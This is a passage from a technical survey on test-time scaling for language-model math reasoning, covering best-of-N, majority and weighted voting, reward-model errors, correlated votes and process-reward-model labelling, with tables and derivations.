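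They tested the method with 128 samples per problem, three generators, two ORMs and five benchmarks, and it beat best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations. On MATH500, with m chosen by the procedure, they found:

| Generator | Reward model | Best-of-N | Majority voting | Weighted voting | Majority of the Bests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ArmoRM | 51.55% | 60.65% | **62.90%** | **62.90%** |
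| Gemma-2-9B | ArmoRM | 52.20% | 52.90% | 53.85% | **56.15%** |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ArmoRM | 60.60% | 66.40% | 67.10% | **68.50%** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRM | 56.65% | 60.65% | 63.55% | **64.30%** |
| Gemma-2-9B | GRM | 54.95% | 52.90% | 56.15% | **57.45%** |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRM | 63.95% | 66.40% | 67.45% | **69.95%** |

The gain over best-of-N ranged from 2.5 to 11.35 points. Plain voting also beat best-of-N in five of the six rows, which fits the case for counting votes alone. But both methods that combine scores with votes beat plain voting in every row, so these reward models did help when a single score could not decide the answer on its own.

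The lead over weighted voting was small, and with a newer Skywork reward model weighted voting sometimes did better. But using ranks instead of raw scores has another advantage. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, weighting Llama-3.1-8B's votes by GRM's scores cut accuracy from 75.75% to 36.35%, while Majority of the Bests scored 78.45%. One possible cause is that some reward models give negative scores, so each extra vote lowers an answer's total, which doesn't happen with ranks.

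Majority of the Bests fails when a wrong answer is the most likely winner of best-of-N. If the six solutions ending in 42 score 0.8 instead of 0.3, and 36 is still the right answer, then 42 wins 70.2% of the draws. Best-of-N can still get such a problem right with a new set of samples, but voting on its winners makes the mistake more consistent.

### When the most common answer is wrong

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested plain voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times. Bahuguna counted a question as a "backfire" if a vote among 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample. This happened on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen (95% confidence interval 49.5% to 63.6%) and 65.7% for Llama (59.1% to 71.7%). Bahuguna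 had formed the hypothesis on 47 of the questions and fixed the thresholds before testing it on the other 151, where the rates were similar.

Voting was still the better choice for someone who only wants the highest average score. It raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses. A vote can't lose more than 50 points on a question, because at most half of the samples can have the right answer when it isn't the most common one. The worst losses were 47 and 46 points. With four options, a vote can gain almost 75 points, because the right answer can be the most common with little more than a quarter of the samples. The largest gains were 66 and 70 points. The backfire rate also counts a loss of one point the same as a loss of 47.

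The result is a serious problem for the claim that wrong answers scatter, but GPQA is an especially hard test of that claim. Each question has only three wrong options, which the question writers designed to be plausible, whereas a wrong answer to an open mathematics problem can be almost any number. Llama also scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Neither model was trained to reason at length, so the rates may be quite different for current reasoning models.

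Agreement was also a poor guide to correctness. Wang and colleagues found on GSM8K that winning answers with a larger share of the vote were more likely to be right, and suggested using this share as a measure of confidence. On GPQA, when at least 75% of a model's samples agreed, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's winning answers were right slightly more often when its samples agreed least. Whether a large majority can be trusted therefore depends on the model and the questions, and a user can't judge this from the vote alone.

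One might try to prevent a wrong consensus by making the samples more varied. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO 3), a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems. The standard system gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, eight attempts at each problem with the same prompt, and gave more weight to attempts in which the model was more certain. Nitarach's reason for varying the prompts was a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

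N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. If ρ is 0.3, eight attempts are worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

Nitarach wrote three other prompts, which told the model to try small cases first, to work backwards, or to classify the problem before solving it. Over 21 runs, the standard system solved 39.3 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Replacing the standard prompt in three of the eight attempts gave a score of 40, as did replacing it in five, and using each of the four prompts twice gave 38. None of these scores is clearly different from the standard system's average, so they don't show that variety hurts, which is what Nitarach concludes, but they give no sign that it helps. The new prompts were weaker on their own, scoring between 36 and 39 when all eight attempts used the same one.

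Nitarach's explanation is that the wrong answers already scatter, and it cites as evidence that every estimate of ρ was negative. The negative estimates don't support this, because each one uses the results on only one problem, and for N attempts the formula always gives −1/(N − 1), however many attempts are correct. For eight attempts this is −0.143, one of the values Nitarach reports. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the model's wrong answers coincide.

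A simpler explanation is that varied prompts help a large vote only if they make the right answer more common than every wrong one. They can do this by spreading the wrong votes over more answers, but a weaker prompt can also take votes from the right answer. Li and colleagues gained 3.3 points on GSM8K by using five prompts. With another model, LaMDA-137B, Wang and colleagues found that a vote over 40 reorderings of the prompt's examples reached 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for ordinary sampling with one prompt.

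### Which failures a verifier could repair

Voting can only be less accurate than a single sample on a question if some of the samples are right. In principle, a perfect verifier could therefore pick a correct answer on every GPQA question where voting hurt accuracy. In a second set of 64 samples per question from Qwen, at least one sample was right on all but about 10 of the 198 questions.

This makes the task look easier than it is. With four options and 64 attempts, a model will often pick the right one by luck or faulty reasoning. A verifier that checks the reasoning properly should reject such a solution, and would then have no correct solution to choose. Lucky guesses are much rarer in open-answer mathematics, so a correct sample is more likely to contain reasoning that a verifier can confirm.

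The generator's own confidence could not replace a verifier. Bahuguna measured the margin by which Qwen favored its chosen option over the next best one. Qwen typically gave its chosen answer almost all the probability, even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer. Within a question, right answers were no more likely than wrong ones to have a very high margin (the difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 2.2). This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found when they weighted votes by the generator's probabilities. Bahuguna concludes that the fix probably has to come from outside the generator's samples, and names trained verifiers and PRMs as candidates.

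In AIMO 3, the organisers estimated that gpt-oss-120b would solve about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts, and about 49 in 100 attempts. The standard system averaged 39.3, about six below the 20-attempt estimate, and its best run scored 42. Nitarach attributes the gap to right answers that were outvoted. Some of it must come from the system making only eight attempts, because neither a vote nor a verifier could select a right answer that would first appear on the fifteenth.

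Nitarach suggests substituting a candidate answer back into the problem, or running code to check it against the problem's conditions, but didn't test a verifier. If a problem asks for a number with certain properties, a program can often check whether the most common answer has them. This check can reject a wrong answer that got seven of eight votes, however convincing the seven solutions are. It works less well when a problem asks for the largest such number or for a count, because a wrong answer can then satisfy every condition that is easy to test.

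## When weighting corrects a wrong majority and when it strengthens it

With only a few dozen samples, the result of a vote often depends on chance. To compare the rules without this effect, Wu and colleagues worked out what each rule returns as the number of samples grows without limit, with the generator and reward model fixed.

Call the probability that a single solution ends in a given answer that answer's share. Since a large enough plain vote returns the answer with the largest share, their first theorem puts the limit of its accuracy at the fraction of problems for which that answer is right. By their second theorem, weighted voting with enough samples returns

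argmaxₐ p(a) · s(a),

where p(a) is the share of answer a and s(a) is the mean score of the solutions that end in it. In smaller samples the spread of the scores matters too, and *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) models it by giving each answer's scores a normal distribution with its own mean and variance.

The proof tracks the lead of the most common answer over the runner-up, which grows by δ per sample on average when their shares differ by δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, then limits the chance that the runner-up is level or ahead after N samples to exp(−Nδ²/2). For shares of 45% and 35%, this bound drops below 5% at 600 samples, though it is conservative, and a normal approximation gives a little over 200. Voting therefore needs many samples when the top two shares are close. Wu and colleagues saw accuracy level off early on GSM8K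 and later on MATH, and suggest that the generator spreads its probability over more solutions when a problem is hard.

### Three outcomes for a wrong majority

Suppose the most common answer is wrong. Let p_c and p_w be the shares of the correct answer and of this wrong one, and s_c and s_w the mean scores of their solutions. After weighting, the wrong answer leads by a factor of

(p_w · s_w) / (p_c · s_c) = (p_w / p_c) · (s_w / s_c).

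The first ratio on the right is the lead in the plain vote, and the second is the reward model's effect on it. There are three possible outcomes:

- If s_c / s_w is greater than p_w / p_c, weighting corrects the majority.
- If s_c is greater than s_w but the ratio falls short of p_w / p_c, weighting narrows the wrong answer's lead without overturning it.
- If s_w is greater than s_c, weighting strengthens the wrong majority.

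The table shows an example of each outcome and a case where the majority was already right. The remaining 20% of solutions are spread over many answers. The last two columns give the approximate chance of returning the right answer with only 25 samples, if every solution gets the mean score for its answer.

| Shares (right, wrong) | Mean scores (right, wrong) | Weighted totals (right, wrong) | Effect of weighting | Plain vote, 25 samples | Weighted vote, 25 samples |
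| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35, 0.45 | 0.8, 0.4 | **0.28**, 0.18 | Corrects a wrong majority | 29% | 82% |
| 0.35, 0.45 | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.245, **0.27** | Narrows a wrong majority | 29% | 41% |
| 0.35, 0.45 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.21, **0.36** | Strengthens a wrong majority | 29% | 12% |
| 0.50, 0.30 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.20, **0.24** | Overturns a right majority | 87% | 36% |

In the second row, the reward model ranks the two answers correctly, but a weighted vote over many samples still returns the wrong one. The right answer's score had to be more than 0.45/0.35, or about 1.29, times the wrong answer's, and it was only 1.17 times as high. With a small sample, this advantage still helps because it narrows the wrong answer's lead, which makes it easier for the right answer to win by chance.

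In both the third and fourth rows, the reward model prefers the wrong answer, but the harm differs. In the third row, a plain vote over many samples already picks the wrong answer, so weighting doesn't lower accuracy. With 25 samples it does lower accuracy somewhat, because it removes most of the cases where the right answer would have won the plain vote by chance. Weighting also creates false confidence by raising the wrong answer's share of the two leading totals from 56% to 63%. A system that answers only when the leader's share is at least 60% would decline after the plain vote but give the wrong answer after the weighted one. Comparing accuracies doesn't show this harm, because both rules pick the wrong answer.

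In the fourth row, accuracy itself falls. When the reward model gives the wrong answer a higher score, a correct majority still wins the weighted vote as long as s_w / s_c is below p_c / p_w. Here s_w / s_c was 2 and p_c / p_w was only 1.67, so the wrong answer won.

Other ways of weighting votes have the same limit on what they can correct. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses no reward model. It regenerates solutions from their opening parts and gives more weight to answers that reappear more often. For problems with only two possible answers, the paper proves that this weighting recovers a correct minority answer if correct answers reappear more reliably than wrong ones and the generator's single-attempt success rate lies within a certain interval. If the correct answer is too rare, the weighting cannot recover it.

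*Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that, even with a perfectly accurate reward model, weighted voting in the worst case falls short of the best choice by a constant amount, however many samples it uses. This can happen when rewards take values between 0 and 1, because a response with a reward of 0.5 gets a larger total than one with a reward of 1 if it is more than twice as common. The problem disappears when the reward model gives every right solution 1 and every wrong one 0, since wrong answers then get no weight.

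### What "better than random" guarantees

Wu and colleagues remark informally, alongside their theorems, that weighted voting should have a higher accuracy limit than majority voting as long as the reward model is "better than random", meaning that it gives correct solutions higher rewards on average. Whether this is true depends on what the average is taken over.

If the right answer has a higher mean score than every wrong answer on every problem, the limit can't fall, because weighting preserves every right majority. Weighting may also correct some wrong majorities, but the limit rises only if at least one of them meets the stricter condition in the first row above.

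Scoring right solutions higher on average across a set of problems guarantees much less. For example, suppose a large plain vote is right on all ten problems in a set. On nine of them, right solutions score 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.3. The tenth is the fourth row of the table, with scores of 0.4 and 0.8. Over all ten, right solutions average 0.85 and wrong ones 0.35, which looks like an excellent reward model. But weighted voting gets the tenth problem wrong, so it does worse than the plain vote.

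The average can mislead within a single problem too. Suppose 40% of solutions are right and score 0.6 on average. Another 30% share one wrong answer and score 0.9, and the last 30% scatter over other wrong answers and score 0.1. The wrong solutions average 0.5, less than the right ones, yet the shared wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 0.27 to 0.24. The scattered answers bring down the average for wrong solutions, but they had too few votes to win anyway. The right answer wins only if the reward model also gives low enough scores to the wrong answer that many solutions share.

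Wu and colleagues consistently found that weighted voting beat majority voting in their experiments. All of these experiments used the same reward model, a Llemma-34B fine-tuned on automatically labelled steps. The reported accuracies cover whole benchmarks, so gains on some problems can hide losses on others. The gain also depends on the generator. Kuang and colleagues found that weighting votes with one Llama-based PRM raised accuracy on MATH500 for four generators and lowered it by two points for the fifth.

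### Best-of-N and the highest-scored mistake

Best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, so mean scores are a poor guide to its accuracy. In the first row of the table, right solutions average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.4. If no right solution scores above 0.95, but one in a hundred of the solutions with the popular wrong answer scores 0.99, best-of-N fails whenever the sample contains one of these high-scoring wrong solutions. The chance of that is 36% with 100 samples and 99% with 1,000. Weighted voting becomes more reliable as the sample grows from 100 to 1,000, because the rare high scores hardly change the wrong answer's mean.

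The opposite can happen in the third row, where right solutions score lower on average, so weighting strengthens the wrong majority. If a few right solutions still score higher than any wrong one, best-of-N selects one of them once the sample is large enough. The same reward model can therefore work well with one rule and badly with the other.

According to Bay and Yearick's *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a perfect verifier lifts best-of-N to pass@N, a scorer that merely favours frequent answers leaves it at the limit of the plain vote, and real reward models fall between the two. As the example shows, however, a reward model that gives a few wrong answers very high scores can do worse than the plain vote. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most theoretical studies of best-of-N exclude this case by assuming an accurate verifier, although verifiers for mathematics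 often recognise only some of the valid responses.

### The best weights, and what they assume

The raw score is only one possible weight. Kuang and colleagues asked which weights would make it most likely that the winning answer is the true one. They start with m candidate answers, all equally likely. The generator reaches the true answer with probability q and each of the others with probability (1 − q)/(m − 1). Let f₁(r) be the frequency with which right solutions receive the score r, and f₀(r) the same for wrong solutions. The derivation then goes as follows:

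1. Suppose that a is the true answer. A solution that ends in a and scores r has probability q · f₁(r).
2. A solution that ends in any other answer and scores r has probability (1 − q)/(m − 1) · f₀(r).
3. If the solutions and their scores are independent, the product of these terms is the probability of the whole sample.
4. Divide this by the product that treats every solution as wrong. The divisor is the same for every a, so the ranking of the answers doesn't change. Solutions with other answers cancel out.
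5. Take logarithms. The total for a is now a sum over the solutions that end in a, and each contributes the weight

w = log[f₁(r) / f₀(r)] + log[q(m − 1) / (1 − q)].

The best rule under these assumptions is a weighted vote. The first term measures how strongly a score of r indicates a correct solution, and the second measures how reliable the generator is on this problem. Without scores, only the second term remains. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the same term for voters of different accuracy and notes that equally accurate voters get the same weight, which makes the plain vote the best rule for samples from one model.

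A weight can be negative, in which case the solution is evidence against its own answer. Suppose q = 0.4 and m = 5, so that the second term is 0.98. A score twice as common among right solutions as among wrong ones gives a weight of 0.69 + 0.98 = 1.67. A score nine times as common among wrong solutions gives a weight of −2.20 + 0.98 = −1.22. Raw scores between 0 and 1 can't count against an answer because they are never negative. Forty-five solutions that score 0.1 total 4.5 and beat five solutions that score 0.8, which total 4.0, even though the reward model gave all forty-five low scores.

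Kuang and colleagues estimated the best weights for pairs of generators and PRMs, and found that low scores had negative weights in every pair. The weight for a given score differed from pair to pair. Weighting each response by the log-odds of its score minus the log-odds of a threshold gave much of the benefit of the best weights. Across 35 pairs, this rule was more accurate than raw weighted voting while using 37% of the compute on MATH and 21% on MATH500. Setting the threshold required problems with known answers.

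The formula assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely, which rules out the case that matters most here, where many samples share the same wrong answer. As long as q is above 1/m, the right answer has the largest share, and a large plain vote selects it without a reward model. A wrong consensus can then arise only by chance in a small sample.

When many solutions make the same mistake, the formula becomes badly overconfident. Suppose that the scores carry no information and that 100 solutions split as in the first three rows of the table, with 35 for the right answer, 45 for one wrong answer and 20 for others. With q = 0.35 and m = 5, each vote multiplies the odds by 2.15. The wrong answer leads by ten votes, so the formula gives it odds of about 2,100 to one over the right answer.

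Shared scoring errors have the same effect. Kuang and colleagues' assumption allows a score to depend on the text of the solution, but the final weights depend only on how common the score is among right and wrong solutions. Suppose a score of 0.8 is twice as common among right solutions as among wrong ones, and ten solutions to a problem reach the same answer and all score 0.8. The formula doubles the odds of that answer for each solution, multiplying them by 1,024 in total. But if all ten scores result from the reward model scoring one shared step highly, quite possibly by mistake, they amount to roughly one piece of evidence and should only about double the odds.

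In principle, weights fitted to each problem could deal with this. If the popular wrong solutions to a problem all score 0.8, a score of 0.8 on that problem is evidence against an answer. Kuang and colleagues found that the best weights varied widely between problems. But they needed the correct answers to estimate these weights, and a model they trained to predict the weights without the answers didn't generalise. They name the independence assumptions as a limitation of the theory.

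### How much correlated votes are worth

The formula that Nitarach used for AIMO 3, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of N votes whose errors have correlation ρ. It comes from summing the variance of each vote and the covariance of each pair of votes, and there are many more pairs than votes. For 64 votes and ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size is 64/19.9, or about 3.2. Adding more votes can't raise it above 1/ρ, here about 3.3. Bay and Yearick explain that survey statisticians apply the same correction when they interview several people from one household.

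In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew 32 solutions to GSM8K problems from each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The effective sample size was only 1.7 to 2.1. They counted a vote as right if more than half of the samples were right. By that rule, Qwen2.5-7B's votes were right 81.9% of the time, compared with about 79% for its single solutions. If the 32 solutions had been independent, the vote would have been right almost every time at that accuracy.

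A vote among 32 samples can be better than a vote among two, even though the samples' correctness is correlated across the benchmark, because the program draws the samples for each problem independently. The correlation arises because some problems are easy, so nearly all samples are right, and others are hard, so nearly all are wrong. Bay and Yearick separated this effect from dependence between attempts at the same problem, using 256 solutions to each MATH500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B in each of five runs. The overall correlation was 0.40, of which dependence between attempts at the same problem contributed 0.0007.

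Effective sample size therefore mainly limits how precisely repeated samples can measure a model's accuracy on a benchmark, and new problems improve that estimate more than new samples do. The vote's accuracy is limited by the fraction of problems for which the most common answer is right, as Wu and colleagues show in their first theorem. For Llama-3.2-1B, the vote levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples, although 88% of the problems had at least one right solution among the 256 samples. More than half of the solutions were right on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where the right answer got the most votes without a majority.

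The same distinction appears in two theoretical results on votes between two answers. *Odds Law* (2026) considers voters who share a common influence, such as the same training. With enough voters, the majority is wrong in exactly the share of cases where this influence pushes their accuracy below one half. If it never does, correlation increases the number of votes needed, but a large enough vote still reaches the right answer. Suppose a generator is right 55% of the time on half of the problems and 95% of the time on the rest. The correlation between its votes is 0.21, which caps the effective sample size at 4.7, yet a large enough vote is right on every problem.

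*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives a case in which the formula also gets the size of the gain wrong. With probability ρ all the voters copy a single vote, and otherwise they vote independently. With 65 voters who are each right 60% of the time and ρ = 0.3, the majority is right 60% of the time when they copy and 95% of the time when they don't, or about 85% overall. The formula gives an effective sample size of 3.2, but three independent voters would be right only 65% of the time.

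For a reward model, the correlation that matters is between its scores for solutions with the same answer. Averaging over many such solutions removes random scoring errors, but an error shared by all the scores stays in the mean score s_w. More samples make the weighted vote's estimate of s_w more accurate, so if s_w is too high, the vote returns the wrong answer more consistently.

### Independent and shared errors measured in 2026

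*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured how verifier errors cluster within a group. GRPO is a training method that samples a group of solutions to each problem and rewards those that do better than the group's average. Xin used 24,998 groups of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-1.5B to problems from GSM8K, MATH and DeepMath-103K. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.530 (95% confidence interval 0.500 to 0.560), so eight verdicts are worth about 1.7 independent ones.

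The correlation depended on the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions, 0.59 for other symbolic expressions and 0.69 for square roots. Incomplete results for a larger generator, Qwen2.5-7B, gave a higher overall correlation of 0.657. Xin treats this as exploratory, partly because the larger model ran in a compressed form.

These verifiers were four sets of rules, not reward models, and they compared only the final answer with the reference answer, without assessing the reasoning. Xin calculated the correlation from the rules' verdicts and didn't use the human labels collected for another part of the study, which makes it hard to separate a verifier's mistakes from the generator's. Xin also warns that the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the problems as well as shared answer forms, since errors that are independent within each problem can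 still cluster across a benchmark.

The last of these caveats matters less than it seems for weighted voting, because the rule compares mean scores on one problem at a time. If a verifier accepts most of the wrong solutions to a problem, s_w is high for that problem and the vote may fail, whether the errors influence one another or each solution is hard to judge. The other two caveats are more serious. Xin's result is a reason to doubt that verifier errors are independent, but we can't use it to estimate how strongly a reward model's errors cluster.

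Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) tested the effect of shared errors more directly in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, a controlled comparison in reinforcement learning, where each training step combines the changes suggested by solutions to many problems. They took a fixed set of solutions by Qwen3-1.7B and flipped some of the correctness labels, either at random or by a shared rule that marked the longest right solutions as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right. Both versions flipped about the same number of labels. They then compared the average training step from each version with the one from correct labels, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means an unrelated one, and a negative value means the step goes partly backwards.

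| Labels flipped | Random flips | Flips by a shared rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 31% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

The values above 1 are due to sampling error in the estimate. Random flips did not change the direction at any rate. With the shared rule, a 20% error rate removed most of the agreement and a 31% rate reversed it.

Wilson and colleagues prove the result for random flips. If each label r, equal to 1 or 0, flips with probability ε, its expected value becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Training of this kind subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant ε and leaves the original signal multiplied by 1 − 2ε. At an error rate of 20%, the average step is therefore 0.6 times as long and points in the same direction.

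Suppose a verifier scores each solution 1 or 0 and errs at random 20% of the time. Right solutions then average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so weighted voting corrects any wrong majority that leads by less than four to one. For example, if the right answer has a 0.35 share of the samples and the wrong one 0.45, their weighted totals are 0.28 and 0.09. Now suppose the verifier still accepts 20% of wrong solutions overall, but accepts every wrong solution to some problems and none to the others. Where it accepts them all, s_w is 1, the maximum score, so weighting can't correct any wrong majority.

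Wilson and colleagues also used majority voting to produce the training labels. The vote mislabelled many problems, but its mistakes pointed in different directions on different problems and largely cancelled out. The cosine was 0.997 (95% interval 0.989 to 1.006) for vote labels and 0.982 (0.974 to 0.991) for an off-the-shelf reward model, a small but systematic deviation. Vote labels still improved accuracy less than correct labels did when training a larger model, Qwen3-4B. After 20 steps, its accuracy on MATH500 in a vote among 64 samples had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote labels and to 84.5% with correct labels.

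The errors that cancelled in training were independent across problems, but weighted voting needs errors that differ between solutions to the same problem. When a vote mislabels a problem, all the solutions with the popular wrong answer get the same wrong label. These errors can average out in a training step, which combines hundreds of problems, but a system choosing an answer to one problem has only the samples for that problem.

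## How a reward model comes to share the generator's errors in training

Random scoring mistakes mostly average out over many samples, so a reward model strengthens a wrong majority only if something in its training makes it favour that particular error. The cause could be the language model it started from, the labels it learned from, or a difference between its training problems and the ones it later scores.

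### A shared base model

A reward model normally starts as a copy of a language model. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team took Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with two layers that output a score. They used the resulting process reward models to score solutions written by the original model. Before it is trained to score solutions, such a reward model processes a problem exactly as the generator does, including any misunderstanding of it.

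Further training doesn't erase this starting point. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma base models on identical data with identical settings. The Llama versions still preferred words about achievement, and the Gemma versions preferred words about relationships. The base models' word probabilities showed the same difference. In one example, two reward models from the same developer scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, and the Llama-based one ranked "Freedom" highest while the Gemma-based one ranked "Love" highest.

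Mathematical ability also seems to carry over from a language model to the reward model built on it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer to a mathematics question out of four. A reward model built on Qwen 7B Instruct scored 71.6%, while four built on Llama models and trained on the same preference data scored between 57.9% and 62.8%.

These results show that a reward model keeps some of its base model's preferences and probably some of its skill, but not that it keeps a specific misconception, such as a habit of counting five favourable outcomes where there are ten. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verifiers accept more wrong solutions from generators whose solutions resemble their own. This fits the conjecture, but two models can also resemble each other because they learned from similar text.

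### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Final-answer labels can teach an ORM to accept flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes two flawed solutions with correct final answers. In one, a confused derivation reaches the correct x = 1003 without justification. The other computes x = −5 instead of 5, but counts as correct because the question asks for |x|. If a generator often makes this sign error, the training data for an ORM trained on its solutions will include cases where the error is labelled correct. When a later problem asks for x itself, the same error could win the vote and also get a high score.

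Flawed solutions with right answers are fairly common. ProcessBench is a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* that 15.3% of these solutions contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. Zhang and colleagues hand-checked right-answer solutions from their own generator and found that a larger share had flawed steps on harder problems. The labels are therefore least reliable on hard problems, where a vote is also most likely to be wrong.

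The program that compares answers causes few of these shared errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, and that the checkers more often err by rejecting a right answer written in an unexpected form.

Lightman and colleagues measured the harm in their small-scale experiment. They trained reward models on the same solutions, labelled either by final answer or by a single verdict per solution from their large PRM, which could reject a right answer with bad reasoning. The models trained on the PRM's verdicts were noticeably better at choosing solutions. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to final-answer labels marking flawed solutions as correct, and add that such solutions may be unusually common in MATH. The experiment shows that final-answer labels make a reward model worse, but not that the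 extra mistakes match the generator's most common wrong answers.

### Step labels from continuations

People can label each step instead, but this is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a procedure that needs only the final answer to each training problem:

1. Take a sampled solution and cut it off after step i.
2. Give the problem and the first i steps to a language model, called the completer, and let it finish the solution N times.
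3. Compare the N final answers with the known answer.
4. Label step i with the share that are right (a soft label), or label it 1 if at least one is right and 0 otherwise (a hard label).
5. Repeat for every step, and train a PRM to predict the labels.

Later papers call this Monte Carlo estimation. Suppose the problem is to find the change from 20 dollars after buying four pens at 3 dollars each. The first step of a solution gives the cost of the pens as 14 dollars. The completer finishes the solution eight times. Five continuations subtract 14 and answer 6, while three recalculate the cost as 12 and give the right answer, 8. The soft label for the step is 3/8, or 0.375. The hard label is 1, which trains the PRM to treat 4 × 3 = 14 as a good step.

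More continuations make this mistake more likely. If the completer recovers from a wrong step with probability p, a hard label based on N continuations is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1, this is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Wang, Li and colleagues saw the effect when they checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and less accurate at higher N. For their training data, they used a 7-billion-parameter completer and N = 8.

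The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time even after a correct step, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time and the correct step is labeled 0. When the right answer is rare, good and bad opening steps can both be labeled 0, and those labels don't help the PRM learn to favor the right answer over a wrong majority.

When *SCAN* tested four models as completers on ProcessBench, labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on problems the completer rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen completer, labels that placed it too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved, because it could correct the mistakes. *SCAN* adjusts for this by dividing some soft labels by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, which raises the labels of correct steps on hard problems. It also takes its step-labelled solutions only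 from problems the model solves often enough, which makes the labels cleaner but leaves out many of the problems on which the model's most common answer is wrong.

Later measurements of label quality were lower than the 86% on GSM8K. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with human labels on steps from Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K dataset. With seven Qwen models as completers, the two agreed on only 61% to 67% of the steps. The problems were harder than those in GSM8K, and using a larger completer didn't improve agreement.

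Xie and colleagues then had a language model read each successful continuation, and counted it as a failure if a later step explicitly corrected the step being labelled. In the pens example, all three successes would count as failures and the wrong step would get the label 0. They also retrained the PRM several times, replacing a label with the PRM's own score wherever the two differed widely. The table shows the effect on ProcessBench and on best-of-N with eight samples. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for locating the first error in flawed solutions and one for recognising that a solution has no errors.

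| Training of the PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuation labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Recoveries discounted | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Recoveries discounted, then retrained | **57.4** | **75.9%** |

Majority voting over the same number of samples scored 75.8%, so the improved PRM only matched it. Retraining can also replace a correct label with the PRM's own mistake if the PRM confidently accepts a wrong step. The average still improved, so most of the changes probably helped, but the remaining errors could be the ones the PRM is most confident about.

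### Labels from continuations, a model and people

Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of step labels. They sampled 860,000 solutions from Qwen models and labelled them once by continuation, with another Qwen model as the completer, and once by asking Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to check every step. They used PRM800K for human labels and the *Math-Shepherd* data as a second set of continuation labels. Each dataset trained a PRM from the same 7-billion-parameter base. The best-of-8 figures are averages over seven benchmarks:

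| Source of the labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | **65.9%** | 40.1 |
| Language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | **56.5** |

The PRM trained on human labels detected errors far better than the others, even though its labels covered the fewest solutions, but it chose answers slightly less well than the PRM trained on the new continuation labels. None of the four PRMs matched majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

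Zhang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how best-of-N scores solutions. It counts a flawed solution with the right answer as a success, so a PRM can lose accuracy by rejecting such a solution but not by overlooking its flaw. In their tests on ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the PRM trained on human labels found the wrong step in 38.2% of cases on average, and one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data in 3.8%. Four openly released PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. These PRMs had in effect become outcome reward models. A good best-of-N result on one generator is therefore weak evidence that a PRM can detect that generator's mistakes.

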